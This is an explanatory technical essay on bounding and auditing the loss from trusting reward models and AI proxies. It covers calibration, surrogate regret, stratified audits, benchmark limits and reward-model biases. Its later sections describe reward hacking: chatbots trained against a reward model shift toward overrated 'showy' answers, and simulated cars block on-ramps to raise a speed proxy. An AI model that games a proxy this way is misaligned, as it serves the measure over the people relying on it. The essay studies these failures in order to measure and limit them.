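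The $250 limit holds for any distribution of prices that is the same for every repair, since the average loss over prices can't exceed the loss at the worst price. It fails if contractors set a different price for each repair. A contractor who charged $1,999 more than each repair was worth would take nearly the full $2,000 every time.

### The calibration decision loss

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, apply the same kind of worst-case reasoning to probability forecasts. Suppose a person trusts a forecast and picks the action with the highest expected payoff according to it. Her calibration loss is how much her expected payoff would rise if the forecasts were calibrated, and it depends on the task. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such loss over all tasks with any number of actions and payoffs between 0 and 1.

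In one example, half the forecasts give a 40 percent chance of rain and half give 60 percent, but it rains on 20 percent of the first group of days and 80 percent of the second. Someone who takes an umbrella when rain is at least 50 percent likely loses nothing by using these forecasts, because corrected ones would lead to the same choices. But someone who takes one when rain is at least 39 percent likely will carry it on every 40 percent day, when the chance of rain is only 20 percent. If her losses from a false alarm and a miss add up to 1, her expected loss on each of those days is 0.19 higher than with corrected forecasts, or 0.095 higher averaged over all days.

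The loss at the worst single threshold estimates the CDL to within a factor of two, even though the CDL covers tasks with many actions. Because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the slope of φ stays between −1 and 1, so the total weight on all thresholds is at most 2. The loss from any task is therefore at most twice the loss at the worst threshold, with stakes scaled as in the umbrella example. The CDL is also at least as large as the loss at that threshold, because the decision there is itself a permitted task.

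The CDL also has a simple relation to the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between the forecasts and the actual frequencies:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The upper limit holds because the loss at any threshold is at most the gap. The lower limit comes from a task in which a person names a number a and receives 1 minus the squared difference between a and the outcome (0 or 1). Her loss from trusting the forecasts is the average squared gap, which is at least the square of the average gap.

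*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives examples showing that two forecasters with the same ECE can have very different CDLs. Suppose an event happens 60 percent of the time and the forecast is always 50 percent. Someone who must guess yes or no, and guesses no at 50 percent, is right 40 percent of the time instead of 60. The ECE is 0.1 and the CDL is 0.2. Suppose instead that the forecasts are evenly spread from 10 to 100 percent and each is 10 points too high. The ECE is still 0.1, but no task loses more than 0.1²/0.9, or about 0.011. The loss is small because, as with the group of repairs, any one threshold falls between the forecast and the true probability in only a small share of cases.

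The CDL does not bound the refinement loss. Even a forecaster who predicts the long-run average every day has a CDL of zero. A principal who knows only the CDL can bound what she would gain by correcting a proxy's scores, but she may still be losing much more because the proxy can't tell good cases from bad ones.

The CDL also can't be estimated reliably from data. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and always equal the true probability. No forecast appears twice in a sample, so with hindsight we could "correct" each one to 0 or 1 to match the outcome. The sample's CDL is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample, although the real CDL is zero.

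One response is to limit which corrections count. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, show that a finite sample is enough if the corrections must be monotone, meaning they never reverse the order of two forecasts. Requiring corrections to change gradually isn't enough, because they can still move slightly above and below a threshold and so fit any pattern of decisions in the sample.

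Bairaktari and colleagues object that monotone corrections can miss real errors, such as overconfidence. That example seems wrong, because moving 90 percent down to 70 and 10 percent up to 30 corrects overconfidence without changing the order. But monotone corrections do miss cases where higher scores go with lower true values, which could happen if a reward model gives its highest scores to answers that merely look impressive.

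In their own solution, the user rounds forecasts before acting on them, so that many cases share each rounded forecast. Coarser rounding makes the actual frequencies easier to estimate but discards information. Their measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss, uses the spacing that balances the two. If it equals 0.02, a user who randomly rounds forecasts up or down to multiples of 1/64, keeping each forecast unchanged on average, can lose at most 0.08 compared with the best rule, chosen in hindsight, for swapping one action for another. With T cases, the error in estimating the measure shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/2), compared with T^(−1/3) for the best earlier measures with a comparable guarantee. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that this error cannot shrink faster than T^(−1/2) for any measure with such a guarantee.

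### From training loss to decision loss

A developer who trains a reward model on comparisons always has one more number available, the log loss. Suppose a fraction p of people prefer response A to response B, and the model predicts q. The excess log loss from predicting q instead of p is the threshold integral with weight 1/(t(1 − t)). Since t(1 − t) is never more than 1/4, the weight is at least 4, and so

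excess log loss ≥ 4 ∫ |p − t| dt over thresholds between p and q = 2(p − q)².

This is Pinsker's inequality for a yes-or-no event.

Now let the model choose the response it expects more people to prefer. If it chooses the less popular one, the share of people who prefer its choice falls by |2p − 1|. For example, picking a response that 40 percent prefer over one that 60 percent prefer loses 0.2. A wrong choice requires q to be on the other side of one half from p, so |2p − 1| is at most 2|p − q|. By Pinsker's inequality, this is at most the square root of twice the excess log loss on that pair. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, so if the average excess is δ,

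expected loss in preference probability ≤ √(2δ).

With δ = 0.02 the limit is √0.04 = 0.2, so following the model lowers the average share of people who prefer the chosen response by at most 20 percentage points. That is a weak guarantee for a model whose predictions are nearly as good as possible, but a loss this large can occur. If people prefer A by 60 to 40 in every pair and the model always predicts just under 50 percent, the excess log loss is only 0.020, yet the model picks the less popular response every time.

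Such a model is unlikely if the true shares vary. Pinsker's inequality also limits the mean squared error of 2q − 1 as an estimate of 2p − 1 to 2δ, so we can reuse the earlier bound for a proxy that errs only near ties. If p is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the density of 2p − 1 is 1/2 and the bound on the loss drops from 0.2 to 0.12. For δ = 0.0002, it drops from 0.02 to 0.006.

Limits of this kind are known as surrogate regret bounds, because the loss used in training is a surrogate for the loss from decisions. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe developed a general method for making them as tight as possible when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and Buja and colleagues adapted the method to any proper score and any threshold. The method starts from the smallest excess training loss that could accompany a wrong choice. For log loss, this is the excess from predicting exactly one half.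 If s stands for |2p − 1|, it equals

½[(1 + s) ln(1 + s) + (1 − s) ln(1 − s)].

Setting this to 0.02 and solving for s gives 0.199, so Pinsker's inequality gives away almost nothing here.

The same derivation works for other training losses. Zhou and colleagues analyze direct preference optimization, a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, and show that other proper losses described by Savage could replace log loss in it. If a loss has a weight of at least k at every threshold, its excess is at least ½k(p − q)², so the limit becomes √(8δ/k). For squared error, k is 2, so an excess of 0.01 gives the same limit of 0.2.

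The log loss also bounds the expected loss from decisions at thresholds other than one half. Suppose the labels record whether people accept or reject a reply, and a system sends a reply only if it predicts that at least 70 percent of people would accept it. If the loss from a wrong decision is the distance between 70 percent and the share who would actually accept the reply, the expected loss is at most √(δ/2), or 0.1 when δ is 0.02.

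### Label noise and unequal stakes

Calculating these limits requires the excess log loss, but a developer observes the total, which includes the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur because people disagree. Gopalan and Hu explain that a developer can't separate the two with a single label per case, because random outcomes would look the same in the data as outcomes that follow a pattern too complex for the model to learn.

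Labels from several people on the same pairs help estimate the unavoidable loss, but they don't fully determine it. Suppose a reward model has a log loss of 0.46 on comparisons it didn't train on, and two labelers agree 73 percent of the time, as they did in OpenAI's study. If every pair has a response that 84 percent of people prefer, the unavoidable loss is 0.44, so δ is about 0.02 and the limit is 0.19. But labelers would also agree 73 percent of the time if people were unanimous on 46 percent of pairs and evenly split on the rest. The unavoidable loss would then be 0.37, δ about 0.09, and the limit 0.41.

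The second case is the worst possible for this agreement rate. The unavoidable loss on a pair is at least 2 ln 2 (about 1.39) times the chance that two independent labelers disagree about it. The developer can therefore subtract 1.39 times the disagreement rate from the measured log loss and use the result as a safe value for δ. This assumes that the labelers judge independently and that the sample is large enough to estimate both numbers well. The resulting limit applies only to pairs drawn the same way as the comparisons.

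Even if δ were known exactly, it would give a limit in preference probability, not in the principal's own units. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under certain axioms about how people choose, the probability of preferring A to B is F(u(A) − u(B)), where u is a utility and F is an increasing function. A higher probability of preferring A therefore means a larger u(A) − u(B), but the size of that difference depends on F.

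If the Bradley-Terry model is right, F is known and we can convert the limit into score points. A score gap of 2 corresponds to a preference share of 88 percent, so |2p − 1| is 0.76 and the gap is 2.63 times that. The ratio is smaller for smaller gaps, so if no true gap is above 2, the expected loss is at most 2.63 × 0.2 = 0.53 points when δ is 0.02. If gaps can be as large as 5, the limit rises to about 1 point.

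To get a limit in dollars, the principal needs a number K such that her stake in a choice never exceeds K × |2p − 1|. With K = $1,000, a limit of 0.2 becomes $200 per choice. If the same model also chooses between safe and dangerous medical advice, K has to be large enough for those choices, which also raises the limit for spelling corrections. She could reduce this problem by finding a separate K and δ for each kind of choice. But if labelers are almost evenly split on a choice that matters a lot to her, perhaps because they can't tell which medical claim is true, then |2p − 1| is close to zero and no reasonable K is large enough.

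## Measuring the loss of a trained reward model

The limits in the previous section are calculated from numbers that a developer already has, and many of the limits are loose. A principal with access to the trained model can estimate her loss more directly by checking a sample of its decisions against her own judgment.

### An audit of actual decisions

Suppose a company that owns many buildings received 10,000 quotes last year, 9,800 for routine repairs and 200 for major works such as new roofs. It wants to know how much it would lose by letting the assistant approve quotes. It first has to settle which decisions the assistant will make, and with which model version, instructions and work-order format, because changing any of these can change the decisions. Then it runs the assistant on last year's quotes, which are a better guide than a public test set because they come from the company's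 intended use.

For each quote in the audit, someone who knows the company's priorities judges how much the repair was worth in dollars. The value minus the price gives both the right decision and the stake. The judge needs the full records and enough time to read them. She shouldn't know what the assistant decided, since that might sway her.

A random sample of 300 quotes would include only about six for major works, where mistakes cost the most. So the company judges 200 routine quotes and 100 major ones, with these results:

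| Type of quote | Share of all quotes | Quotes judged | Wrong decisions | Loss per wrong decision | Average loss per quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine repairs | 98% | 200 | 20 | $150 | $15 |
| Major works | 2% | 100 | 5 | $8,000 | $400 |

A plain average over the 300 quotes would be $143, which is too high because major works make up a third of the sample but only 2 percent of all quotes. Weighting each type by its real share gives 0.98 × $15 + 0.02 × $400 = $22.70 per quote.

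The same correction works for any sampling plan. If decision i has probability pᵢ of entering the audit and a loss of ℓᵢ, then

estimated loss per decision = (1/N) × the sum of ℓᵢ/pᵢ over the audited decisions,

where N is the number of decisions in the whole record. Decision i contributes ℓᵢ/pᵢ with probability pᵢ, which averages to ℓᵢ, so the estimate is right on average. This fails if some decisions have no chance of selection.

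The standard error used for the interval is the square root of the sum of W²s²/n over the two types of quote, where W is the type's share of quotes, s is the standard deviation of its losses and n is the number judged. Here s is about $45 for routine repairs and $1,744 for major works, so the standard error is $4.70 and the 95 percent interval runs from about $14 to $32. The company should report this interval beside the 90 percent agreement rate, because major works account for 1 percent of the mistakes but 35 percent of the loss.

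If these figures hold for all the quotes, a simple random sample of 300 has a 74 percent chance of containing no mistake on major works. In that case, the company would estimate a loss of about $15, with an interval of roughly $10 to $20 that excludes the true loss.

Even the better audit found only five expensive mistakes. An exact 95 percent interval for 5 errors in 100 is 1.6 to 11.3 percent, so major works could contribute from $3 to $18 per quote. To get the most precise estimate from a fixed number of judgments, the company should choose each n in proportion to W × s, because one more judgment of either type then reduces the variance by the same amount. Here that means about 170 routine quotes and 130 major ones. A small pilot can provide rough values of s.

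### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose the company judges 300 randomly chosen quotes and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is 0.00994, so the company can't rule out an error rate of up to about 1 percent. For a sample of n decisions with no mistakes, the limit is about 3/n.

The sample provides little information about how much is at stake in mistakes that don't appear in it. If the largest stake is $50,000, the company can conclude only that its expected loss is below 1 percent of that, or $500 per quote. Lowering this limit to $5 would require a sample of 30,000 quotes with no mistakes, three times as many quotes as the company receives in a year.

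Sampling major and routine quotes separately can lower the limit a lot. If the company judges all 200 major quotes and finds no mistakes, the error rate on future major works is at most about 1.5 percent, so they contribute at most 0.02 × 0.015 × $50,000 = $15. If it also finds no mistakes in 300 routine quotes, and no routine stake exceeds $2,000, routine repairs contribute at most $20. The limit is then $35 instead of $500, but the chance that both parts hold is only guaranteed to be at least 90 percent. The limit also applies only while future quotes resemble last year's.

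### What benchmark accuracy predicts

A benchmark is a fixed public test that lets developers compare models without an audit. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model scores four responses, only one of which is right, so guessing gets 25 percent. The best model in the paper's published ranking averaged 84.1 percent. It scored 98.4 percent at spotting off-topic answers but only 66.3 percent at checking precise instructions, such as a request to avoid the letter u.

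The average gives each area the same weight, although the smallest has 102 prompts and the largest 495. A principal can replace those weights with her own. If three quarters of her decisions involve precise instructions and the rest involve safety, she should expect the same model to score about 74 percent. But she can't turn this score into an expected loss, because the benchmark doesn't record the stakes of each decision. It also compares responses to the same prompt, which doesn't test how well a model accepts or rejects a single response.

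Malik and colleagues tested whether accuracy predicts practical results by having 113 reward models choose the best of 16 chatbot answers to questions from seven other tests. The correlation between average benchmark scores and average results was 0.87. That is good evidence for a principal whose delegate will choose among ready-made answers, though the other tests, like the benchmark, count successes without weighting them by what is at stake.

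The link was much weaker when 17 reward models supplied the rewards for training a chatbot. Those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, while some of the highest scorers did badly because they had started from a different language model than the chatbot had. The earlier *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports a higher correlation than other benchmarks for both uses, but it still relates accuracy to results without measuring the loss from mistakes.

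*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward models with nearly equal accuracy can have very different effects when used to train a chatbot. The paper compares two models that write out their reasons before choosing between two responses. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks, but a chatbot trained with one of them as its judge kept improving, while the same chatbot trained with the other collapsed.

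When the judge that led to the collapse reached the right verdict on pairs from RewardBench 2, its reason didn't match a reference explanation 36.7 percent of the time, compared with 20.1 percent for the other judge. Lai and colleagues then trained new judges to match the reference explanations. The larger one gave mismatched reasons for 14.6 percent of its correct verdicts, compared with 29.0 percent for a similar judge trained only on verdicts. The researchers also report that chatbots trained with the new judges improved consistently. These results support the proposed explanation for the collapse, although the same language model prepared the reference explanations and checked the judges' reasons. None of these tests measured how a judge's errors varied with what was at stake.

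### Which values the scores reflect

A judge that is right for the wrong reason will make mistakes when that reason no longer leads to the right answer. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models for this in *Deep Value Benchmark*. In their example, a patient always picks doctors who explain treatments at length, and all of them happen to practice family medicine. An assistant might learn that she wants clear explanations, or only that she wants family doctors.

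In the experiment, each model read 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. The user always preferred options that combined one value, such as avoiding harm, with one surface feature, such as formal language. The model then had to predict the user's choice when one option had the value and the other had the surface feature. Across about 105,000 responses, the models chose the option with the value only 30 percent of the time. More examples made almost no difference, and explicitly telling the models to follow the value raised the rate only to 33 percent.

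The user's past choices fit both explanations equally well, so a model that follows the surface feature isn't making a logical error. The experiment also has no human score for comparison, because the volunteers who checked the material were told the user's values. The models learned from examples in a prompt, whereas a reward model is trained on many comparisons. The experiment measures which option a model chooses but not how much is at stake in each choice.

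Suppose a value and a surface feature point to different answers in only 2 percent of real decisions, and a proxy follows the surface feature in 70 percent of those. The proxy would still agree with the principal 98.6 percent of the time. To measure the loss from the other 1.4 percent, the principal has to deliberately include such cases in an audit and then weight them by how often they occur in real decisions.

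A reward model may also reflect the priorities of people unlike the principal. Elle (*Reward Model Perspectives*, 2025) had seven reward models score the possible answers to 493 survey questions, converted the scores into a share for each answer, and compared these shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. The ranking of groups by closeness of match was fairly consistent, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. Elle found no evidence that prompts could steer the models away from their biases.

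Elle also reports that models' overall agreement with people in a second dataset ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that difference may come from the arbitrary unit of the scores, since multiplying a model's scores by ten would make its calculated shares far more extreme. The study assigns no stakes, and survey opinions have no right answers from which to calculate a loss.

Some of these differences arise before a developer collects any comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found significant differences in values among 10 leading reward models and traced them to the language models that developers started from. An overall average can also hide who bears the mistakes. *Rejected Dialects* reports that reward models were 4 percent less accurate on average for texts in African American Language than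 for texts in White Mainstream English. Both studies concern preferences or accuracy rather than stakes, so a principal who serves several groups would need to judge the stakes for each.

In *Misaligned by Reward*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested whether reward models prefer socially undesirable responses. In the paper's first version, the best of seven models preferred the safe response in 70.5 percent of 1,183 pairs, while the reward model Beaver 7B preferred the unsafe one in 86 percent. The revised version, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, covers 27 models and looks closely at five that score highly on the first RewardBench.

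One of the five, Skywork-8B, scored the stereotypical sentence higher than its opposite in 64 percent of pairs about gender and 58 percent of those about occupations, but scored the opposite higher in 57 percent of pairs about race and 60 percent of those about religion. These biases canceled in the average, so the stereotype scored higher in 51 percent of all 2,123 pairs, which looks neutral. Mistakes in opposite directions wouldn't cancel in an expected loss, because both add to it.

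Across 24 models, RewardBench scores correlated at 0.80 with average accuracy on safety and ethics questions, but hardly at all with the size of gender bias in a separate test. Among the 13 models trained specifically to give rewards, the first correlation was only 0.48, which could be due to chance. The study measures preferences, accuracy and some score gaps, but not how much each wrong decision would matter.

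### Whether there is a stable proxy utility

The formulas in earlier sections use one proxy value for each option. A reward model assigns one number to any fixed text, so its rankings of such texts can't be circular. But it may assign different numbers to two work orders that describe the same repair. A chatbot that picks between options without scoring them may have no underlying number for each option.

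The best-known evidence that chatbots have something like a utility comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or a ceramic mug. They asked each question 20 times, half the time with the options reversed, and fitted a utility to the answers. For GPT-4o, the fitted utility predicted 92 percent of choices on pairs not used in the fitting, compared with about 50 percent for random answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

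Averaging over both orders hides some instability, however. If a model always picked whichever option came first, its average preference would be 50–50, which looks like indifference. GPT-4o chose its favored option 90.3 percent of the time on average. If order caused the whole shortfall from 100 percent, reversing the order would change its answer in about 19 percent of pairs. The real figure may be much lower, but we can't tell from the average.

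The later results from Ghazaryan and Dönmez show that wording and format can strongly affect a reward model's choices. In a test that varied only the gender of a pronoun or noun, the five models each changed between 9 and 32 percent of their choices when given an explicit instruction to complete a sentence. In another test, InternLM2-7B preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 56 percent of pairs. With an explicit instruction to continue the text, that fell to 13 percent.

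These findings are compatible because a system's preferences can be stable when averaged over many presentations even if its individual decisions depend on the presentation. The fitted utility is then useful for describing the system's tendencies, but the principal's loss comes from individual decisions, each made on whatever wording the system is given.

Fortunately, the audit doesn't require a proxy utility. It needs only the decisions, the right answers and the stakes. If the assistant says yes to a repair under a share q of the wordings it will meet, and the repair is worth X more than its price, the expected loss is

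X(1 − q) if X is positive, and |X|q if X is negative.

Suppose the repair worth $6,000 is quoted at $5,000. With one wording, the assistant values the repair at $8,000 and accepts. With another, equally common wording, it values the repair at $4,500 and refuses, which loses $1,000. The expected loss is therefore $500, but an auditor who tries only the first wording will record zero.

The company can detect this problem before judging any repairs. If two wordings mean the same thing to the company but lead to opposite decisions, one decision must be wrong. The error rate averaged over the two wordings is therefore at least half the rate at which decisions flip. The pronoun test has no right answers, but flip rates of 9 to 32 percent in ordinary decisions would mean error rates of at least 4.5 to 16 percent.

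Averaging a reward model's scores over several wordings of the same quote reduces the part of the loss that comes from variation, much as averaging over training runs does. Using a fixed template also helps, but the company has to repeat the audit if it changes the template. The company should count all wordings of one quote as a single case when calculating the interval, because judging 10 wordings of each of 30 quotes provides much less information about the loss than judging 300 different quotes.

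### Errors in the judgments

An audit also depends on the people who supply the right answers, and they can disagree without any of them being mistaken. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) points out that fitting one reward to many people's judgments combines their preferences, so the result depends on how the method weighs them. The company has to decide whose priorities count before it can call any judgment wrong.

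Random errors by the judges make the assistant's loss look larger than it is, on average. The loss on a repair is max(0, X) − Xd, where d is 1 if the assistant says yes and 0 if it says no. If a judge's estimate of X is right on average and her errors don't depend on d, her estimate of the second term is also right on average. But the first term is convex in X, so her errors can raise its average but not lower it.

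Suppose a repair worth $6,000 is quoted at $5,900, and the assistant correctly accepts. If a judge is equally likely to value the repair at $5,700 or $6,300, the judge will record a $200 loss half the time, so the estimated loss averages $100 instead of zero. Averaging several independent valuations before calculating the loss reduces this error. When the company compares two assistants on the same quotes, max(0, X) appears in both losses and cancels, so random errors don't favor either assistant.

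Errors that all the judges share are more dangerous, particularly if they occur only in cases that are hard to evaluate. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, analyzes labels that are biased in a fraction α of contexts. There are two possible worlds, in which different actions are best in the hard contexts. Gaikwad argues that after n labels, the worst-case average loss in value is still at least

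(γ/4) exp(−nακ), with κ = 4ε artanh(2ε).

Here γ is the loss from following the best policy for the wrong world, and ε is how far the labels are from 50–50. If 1 percent of contexts are hard and ε is 0.1, then κ is 0.081, and 10,000 labels bring this limit close to zero.

The formula is too optimistic for the biased labels that the paper defines. Suppose that in one world action A is better and labels favor it 60 percent of the time. In a second world B is better, but because of the bias, labels still favor A 60 percent of the time. The labels look the same in both worlds, so no learning method can tell the worlds apart, however many labels it has. If a wrong guess loses γ in either world, every method has an expected loss of at least γ/2 in one of them. Gaikwad's limit still holds, but its decline with n describes labels that favor the better action in both worlds, if only weakly.

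The same correction applies to Gaikwad's proposed remedy, a signal that identifies the hard contexts so that a learner can concentrate its queries on them. If the labels are weak but unbiased, a majority vote over about 230 labels from hard contexts reduces the expected loss to 1 percent of γ. If the labels are biased, more votes only make the wrong answer look more certain, but the signal is still useful because it shows which contexts need a better judge.

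Suppose 2 percent of repairs address hidden damage that ordinary judges can't see. The assistant learned from similar judges, so it refuses these repairs, and each refusal loses the company $5,000. The expected loss from hidden damage is therefore $100 per quote. If the same judges audited the assistant, they would estimate this loss at zero, however many quotes they checked.

Specialists who inspect the buildings can correct the estimate without judging every quote. The company can have ordinary judges assess 3,000 quotes and specialists reassess a random 300, then adjust the ordinary judges' average loss by the average difference between the two groups' figures on those 300. If the ordinary judges find an average loss of $20 and the specialists' figures are $100 higher on average, the corrected estimate is $120. But with only about six cases of hidden damage among the 300, the 95 percent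 interval runs from roughly $40 to $200. If the company knows that such damage is more common in older buildings, it can narrow the interval by sending specialists to more of them and reweighting the results.

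## When training and optimization change which choices arise

An audit of last year's quotes predicts next year's loss only if contractors keep quoting as they did before the assistant took over. The threshold integral, the normal formula and the calibration split all rely on this assumption of independent choices. If the proxy's errors make the decisions it gets wrong more common, the estimated average loss can be far too low.

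### A contractor who knows the proxy value

Suppose a contractor learns that the assistant values the $6,000 repair at $8,000. He quotes $7,999, the assistant accepts, and the owner loses $1,999 instead of an average of $200. The contractor can find the assistant's limit without access to the reward model by raising his price a little on each similar job until the assistant refuses.

The direction of the error now matters a great deal. An assistant that values the repair at $4,000 also loses the owner an average of $200 per quote when prices are evenly spread. But a contractor who knows that figure and can still profit at $3,999 will quote $3,999, and the owner will get a repair worth $6,000 to her at that price. If his costs are $5,000, there is no deal, but she loses little if he would otherwise have charged $5,999. An owner who expects sellers to study her assistant therefore has a reason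 to set its valuations low.

### A limit on the loss after a change

Contractors may adjust their prices less completely than this. We can limit the new loss if we know how far the choice distribution has moved. Let P(d) be the old probability of decision d, Q(d) the new one, ℓ(d) the loss on that decision, and L the old expected loss. Then

new loss − L = Σ (Q(d) − P(d)) ℓ(d) = Σ P(d) (Q(d)/P(d) − 1)(ℓ(d) − L).

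Subtracting L inside the sum changes nothing, because P and Q both add up to 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares, so

new loss ≤ L + √(χ² × variance of the old loss),

where χ² (chi-squared) is the average of (Q(d)/P(d) − 1)² under the old probabilities, which equals Σ Q(d)²/P(d) − 1. It is zero if nothing has changed and large if something rare has become common.

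For the assistant with the $8,000 valuation, the old loss averages $200. Its average square is 266,667, so its variance is 266,667 − 200² = 226,667 and its standard deviation is $476. If all quotes move to the range from $7,000 to $8,000, each price there becomes ten times as likely, so χ² is 10 − 1 = 9. The limit on the new average loss is then $200 + √9 × $476, or about $1,630, and the actual average is $1,500.

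| Change in the quotes | χ² | Limit on the new loss | Actual new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share between $7,000 and $8,000 doubles to 20 percent | 0.11 | $359 | $344 |
| Each price becomes as common as the loss it causes is large | 5.7 | $1,333 | $1,333 |
| Even from $7,000 to $8,000 | 9 | $1,628 | $1,500 |
| Even from $7,900 to $8,000 | 99 | $4,937 | $1,950 |
| Always $7,999 | infinite | none | $1,999 |

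No quote can cost the owner more than the $2,000 error, so the limit is useless once prices are concentrated in a range narrower than about $650. For smaller shifts it is quite accurate. It is also easy to calculate, because the owner can take the variance from her audit and estimate χ² by comparing old and new quotes, without judging any more repairs. But if the audit missed a rare and expensive kind of mistake, her estimate of the variance will be too low. And if a decision never arose before, P(d) is zero and the limit is infinite.

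### Training a system to win the reward model's approval

A developer who trains a chatbot to score highly on a reward model changes the choices much as the contractor does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the trained chatbot may often produce outputs that were rare or missing in the comparisons used to train the reward model.

Suppose 50 percent of a chatbot's answers are weak, 49 percent are sound and 1 percent are showy. People find 20 percent of the weak answers acceptable, 90 percent of the sound ones and 10 percent of the showy ones. A reward model scores weak answers 0, sound answers 2 and showy answers 6. It badly overrates showy answers, but they are so rare that its scores still have a correlation of 0.83 with the probability that an answer is acceptable.

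Developers usually penalize the chatbot for moving away from its original behavior, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new chatbot's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new chatbot is to give an answer than the original was. If the penalty is β times this divergence, the best chatbot gives each answer with probability proportional to its original probability times exp(score/β). A smaller β means a weaker penalty and more pressure to score well.

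| Pressure (1/β) | Average score | Showy answers | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 10% | 65% |
| 1 | 3.9 | 49% | 46% |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 89% | 19% |

A little optimization pressure helps because it mostly replaces weak answers with sound ones, but more pressure replaces sound answers with showy ones. Suppose a program publishes every answer that scores above 1, using the same reward model throughout. Showy answers make up 2 percent of what it publishes at first and more than half when the pressure reaches 1.

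Experiments produce the same curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which a fixed reward model stood in for human judges. The true reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the chatbot's KL divergence from its starting point, then declined.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that fits this pattern. A proxy qualifies as reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward under some base behavior, such as that of the original chatbot. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base behavior did. Their main theorem limits the damage. If g is the rise in the proxy reward and h the rise in the true reward, each in standard deviations under the base behavior, then

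h ≥ (g − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

The inequality used to derive the limit on the new loss also gives this result. If we put both rewards in standard units and subtract r times the true reward from the proxy reward, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r² under the base behavior. The change in behavior can therefore raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). The remainder's new average is g − rh, and rearranging gives the theorem.

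For the three kinds of answer, χ² is 0.97 at a pressure of 0.5. The theorem then guarantees that the share of acceptable answers rises by at least 9.5 percentage points, and it rises by 10.7. At a pressure of 1, χ² is 24, and the theorem guarantees only that the share falls by at most 8.2 points; it falls by 8.1.

This suggests penalizing χ² instead of the KL divergence, as Laidlaw and colleagues recommend. The two can differ greatly for rare outputs. If a chatbot starts giving a one-in-a-million answer 1 percent of the time, the KL divergence is only 0.08, while χ² is about 100.

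The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues support penalties in general more clearly than they support χ² over KL. In all five test environments, training on the proxy without a penalty gave a lower true reward than the base behavior. In a traffic simulator, for example, the proxy was average speed, and the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. In the chatbot test, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The base chatbot scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength, but a principal usually can't observe it. Their theorem suggests a strength that depends on r, which she would have to estimate from a sample of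 judged outputs.

### What a very high score is worth

The assistant doesn't need a clever contractor or a training run to suffer from selection. It is enough that many proposals arrive and only those with high scores go ahead. Suppose the value of proposals, net of price, is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of $1,000, and the assistant's errors are independent of value and have the same distribution. A proposal that it scores at $3,000 is then worth $1,500 on average. Value and error are interchangeable here, so each accounts for half of the score. If their variances differ, the real share of a high score is

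variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error).

An owner who knows this ratio can remove the calibration loss by scaling the scores down. Higher scores still mean higher value, so being more selective continues to help.

Raising the approval threshold can stop helping if errors are occasionally huge. Suppose the assistant scores 999 proposals in 1,000 perfectly and overvalues the other by $10,000. If it approves every proposal that scores above $2,000, the approved proposals are worth $2,270 on average. If the owner raises the threshold to $4,000, the average drops to $130, because only about one proposal in 30,000 is really worth that much and nearly all those approved are overvalued.

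A bar of $12,000 would restore the average, because a $10,000 error alone can't clear it. But no bar is high enough if the errors are heavy-tailed, which means that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error determines whether pushing the measure too far is merely useless for the true goal or actively harmful. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

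Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results of this kind. The first is about selecting only options that score above a bar. If value and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the average value of the selected options falls back to the average of all options as the bar rises, because selection then favors only large errors. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected options instead grows without limit.

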